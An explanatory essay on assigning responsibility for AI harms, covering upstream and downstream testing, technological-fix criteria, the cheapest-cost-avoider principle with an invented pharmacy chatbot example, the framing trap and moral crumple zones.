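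McDermid and colleagues want upstream testers to pass on the general ways a model goes wrong, so that downstream engineers can look for the consequences. For example, models often do worse in conditions that differ from their training data, so an engineer working on a driverless car would ask whether French and German road signs differ enough to cause a crash. Regulators could divide the work similarly. A maritime authority would judge AI that plans voyages, while a national AI regulator would handle direct uses of general models and failures that cross industries, such as every transport booking system breaking down at once.

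The main difficulty is that many people use general models directly. When a company builds a navigation system on a model, its engineers can list the hazards. When someone asks a chatbot about a rash, a tax form or a poison, there is no engineer in between, and no list of uses would be complete. McDermid describes how hard it is to cover every use even for an electric car motor, because analysing every possible arrangement of motors and wheels is more complicated than analysing one real car. The paper also concedes that engineers do most classical safety analysis by hand, which is unworkable at the scale and speed of AI.

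### Can a model be safe if nobody has defined unsafe uses?

David Manheim, a researcher who writes on AI risk, draws a stricter conclusion from engineering. Engineers rate a metal rod for a certain load, temperature and length of time, and they can test whether it meets that rating. A language model usually has no list of what it must never do or where people must not use it, so there are no requirements to test it against. Manheim concludes that a model released without such limits, and without evidence that it meets a relevant standard, is unsafe. On this view, no one can check a company's claim that its chatbot is safe for everything.

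The best objection to Manheim's wording came from a reader, who replied that writing a standard for a rod doesn't make the rod stronger. The standard does change what people can justifiably claim about the rod and how sensible it is to build a car with it. Manheim accepted that his point was about people's confidence in claims of safety.

Another reader noted that outside testers had shown GPT-4 was unlikely to fail in certain dangerous ways inside any system that wasn't already dangerous. This supports O'Keefe, because a model that is too weak to do something is safe in that respect in every setting. But McDermid and colleagues doubt that developers can make a strong case that a model is safe because it lacks an ability without understanding how the model works internally.

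Another objection is that testing has value even without a standard. In the exchange *AI safety “thought” is more-or-less evenly distributed*, Manheim replied that evaluations and red-teaming are a great idea. He was criticising people who treat the tests as proof of safety. His argument is therefore most useful for demanding that developers state which uses they have tested a model for and which they advise against. It is much less useful for deciding who should prevent the uses they advise against.

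### When a technological fix works

Two older tests from outside AI are useful for that decision. Alvin Weinberg, who saw safer cars as a technological fix, wanted to replace problems of human behaviour with easier engineering problems. For example, he proposed relieving water shortages by desalinating seawater with nuclear power instead of persuading millions of people to use less water.

In 2008 Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson published three rules in *Nature* for predicting when such a fix will succeed:

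1. The technology must contain most of the link between cause and effect, so that it works without much help from the people and institutions around it.
2. People must be able to judge its effects by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria.
3. Research is most likely to help if it improves a standard technical core that already exists.

Vaccination meets all three criteria. A good vaccine protects most children even if the clinic is badly run. Teaching children to read does not meet all three, because success depends on the teacher, the school and the home, and experts disagree about methods.

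Suppose a hospital's AI assistant sometimes adds a prescription to the wrong patient's record. The hospital installs software that blocks the prescription unless the number on the patient's wristband matches the record. The software stops the error directly, the hospital can count wrong prescriptions, and numbered wristbands already exist, so under the rules this problem is well suited to a technical fix. Now suppose the hospital wants the assistant to make patients less lonely. The result depends on families and nurses, people disagree about how to measure it, and there is no established method to build on. Under the rules, a better model would probably contribute little by itself.

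But the rules depend on how people describe the problem. If the nurses are badly overworked, they may keep a spare wristband at the desk and scan that instead. Whether the software works then depends partly on staffing, so what looked like an engineering problem is also a management problem. Sarewitz and Nelson's first rule is the right one to check, but checking it requires examining more than the technology.

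### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi gave a different test in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). To minimise the combined cost of accidents and their prevention, he argued, the law should place liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to weigh the cost of a precaution against the cost of the accidents it would prevent.

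As an invented example, a pharmacy chain's chatbot gives wrong advice about doses, which causes $2 million of harm a year. Three parties could each reduce it:

| Who acts | Precaution | Yearly cost | Harm prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | Retrain the model | $900,000 | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| The pharmacy chain | Connect the chatbot to its database of doses | $150,000 | $1,600,000 | $1,450,000 |
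| Customers | Check each answer against the leaflet | $800,000 of their time | $1,200,000 | $400,000 |

The pharmacy chain should be liable. But if 100 similar chains use the model and retraining helps them all equally, retraining costs only $9,000 per chain. Connecting its database still leaves each chain with $400,000 of harm. If retraining halves that, it saves $200,000 per chain for $9,000, so the developer should retrain the model and each chain should connect its database. Making only the chains liable would lead to both steps only if the chains could bargain with the developer for a better model.

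Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, apply the principle to AI. They suggest that developers and the companies that deploy models may be best placed to prevent unpredictable failures such as hallucinations, and that users may be best placed to prevent deliberate misuse. For sexual images of children, they suggest making everyone in the chain of production jointly liable. They acknowledge that people will disagree about who could have prevented a harm most cheaply and who should have.

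The principle has a limit when misuse is deliberate. An attacker can prevent an attack without spending anything, by not carrying it out, but liability won't influence an attacker whom courts can't identify or reach. For this reason, Curl and Rozenshtein recommend considering enforcement separately.

A deeper objection is that the cost of preventing misuse depends on what companies have already chosen to build. A developer that never installed a way to detect misuse can truthfully say that preventing it would be expensive. If a court accepts today's costs, it rewards that neglect and teaches other developers not to build the tools that would make them the cheapest avoider. Courts can correct for this by asking what prevention would have cost if the company had planned for it, but most of the evidence is in the company's own records.

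### Leaving out the institution

Both tests can mislead if people draw the boundary of the problem in the wrong place. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Andrew Selbst and colleagues call one version of this mistake the "framing trap". Their example is software that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. Engineers may make its scores fair by some mathematical definition, but judges decide how to use them. If judges follow the scores for some defendants and overrule them for others, the court's decisions can be unfair even though the scores meet that definition.

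*A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, another essay from the Knight Institute, describes the same trap in efforts to reduce AI risk by improving models alone. It compares them to the response to Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people in 2005. After the levees broke, the government built a $14.5 billion flood control system, but weakened public services and other failing infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths. The authors recommend starting with the harm and working back to its causes, rather than imagining what might follow from a model's abilities.

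A company can also fall into the trap by treating everything its usage policy forbids as outside the problem. The essay points out that car makers must allow for "ordinary abuse", the predictable ways people mistreat a car, whether or not the contract prohibits them. By that standard, a rule against discussing self-harm with a chatbot would not excuse its designer from allowing for those conversations.

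Widening the frame has no natural limit. Poverty, schooling and the housing market all affect who gets hurt in a flood, but an engineer who waited for a complete account of them would never repair the levee. A company can also use a broad analysis to avoid responsibility, by answering every complaint with the faults of the rest of society. The idea of a framing trap is therefore more useful for finding causes that a narrow analysis missed than for excusing whoever controls an obvious cause.

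### Blaming the nearest human

The opposite mistake is to hold the nearest person responsible for a failure that the system largely caused. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes, although the panel was misleading.

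AI agents that ask for approval can create the same situation. If an employee has to approve 400 actions a day and can see only a one-line description of each, they will eventually approve a harmful one. The company can then say that a human made the decision and blame the employee, even though the approval step was not an effective safeguard.

People can also use Elish's idea to excuse too much. Some people working with a machine do have the time, knowledge and authority to prevent the harm, and they may stop checking if they expect the machine's maker to take the blame. The lawyers in the Avianca case, for example, could have looked up the decisions they cited. Whether someone was a crumple zone or was careless depends on what they could have known and done at the time, so a fair investigation has to examine what the machine showed them and how long they had to respond.
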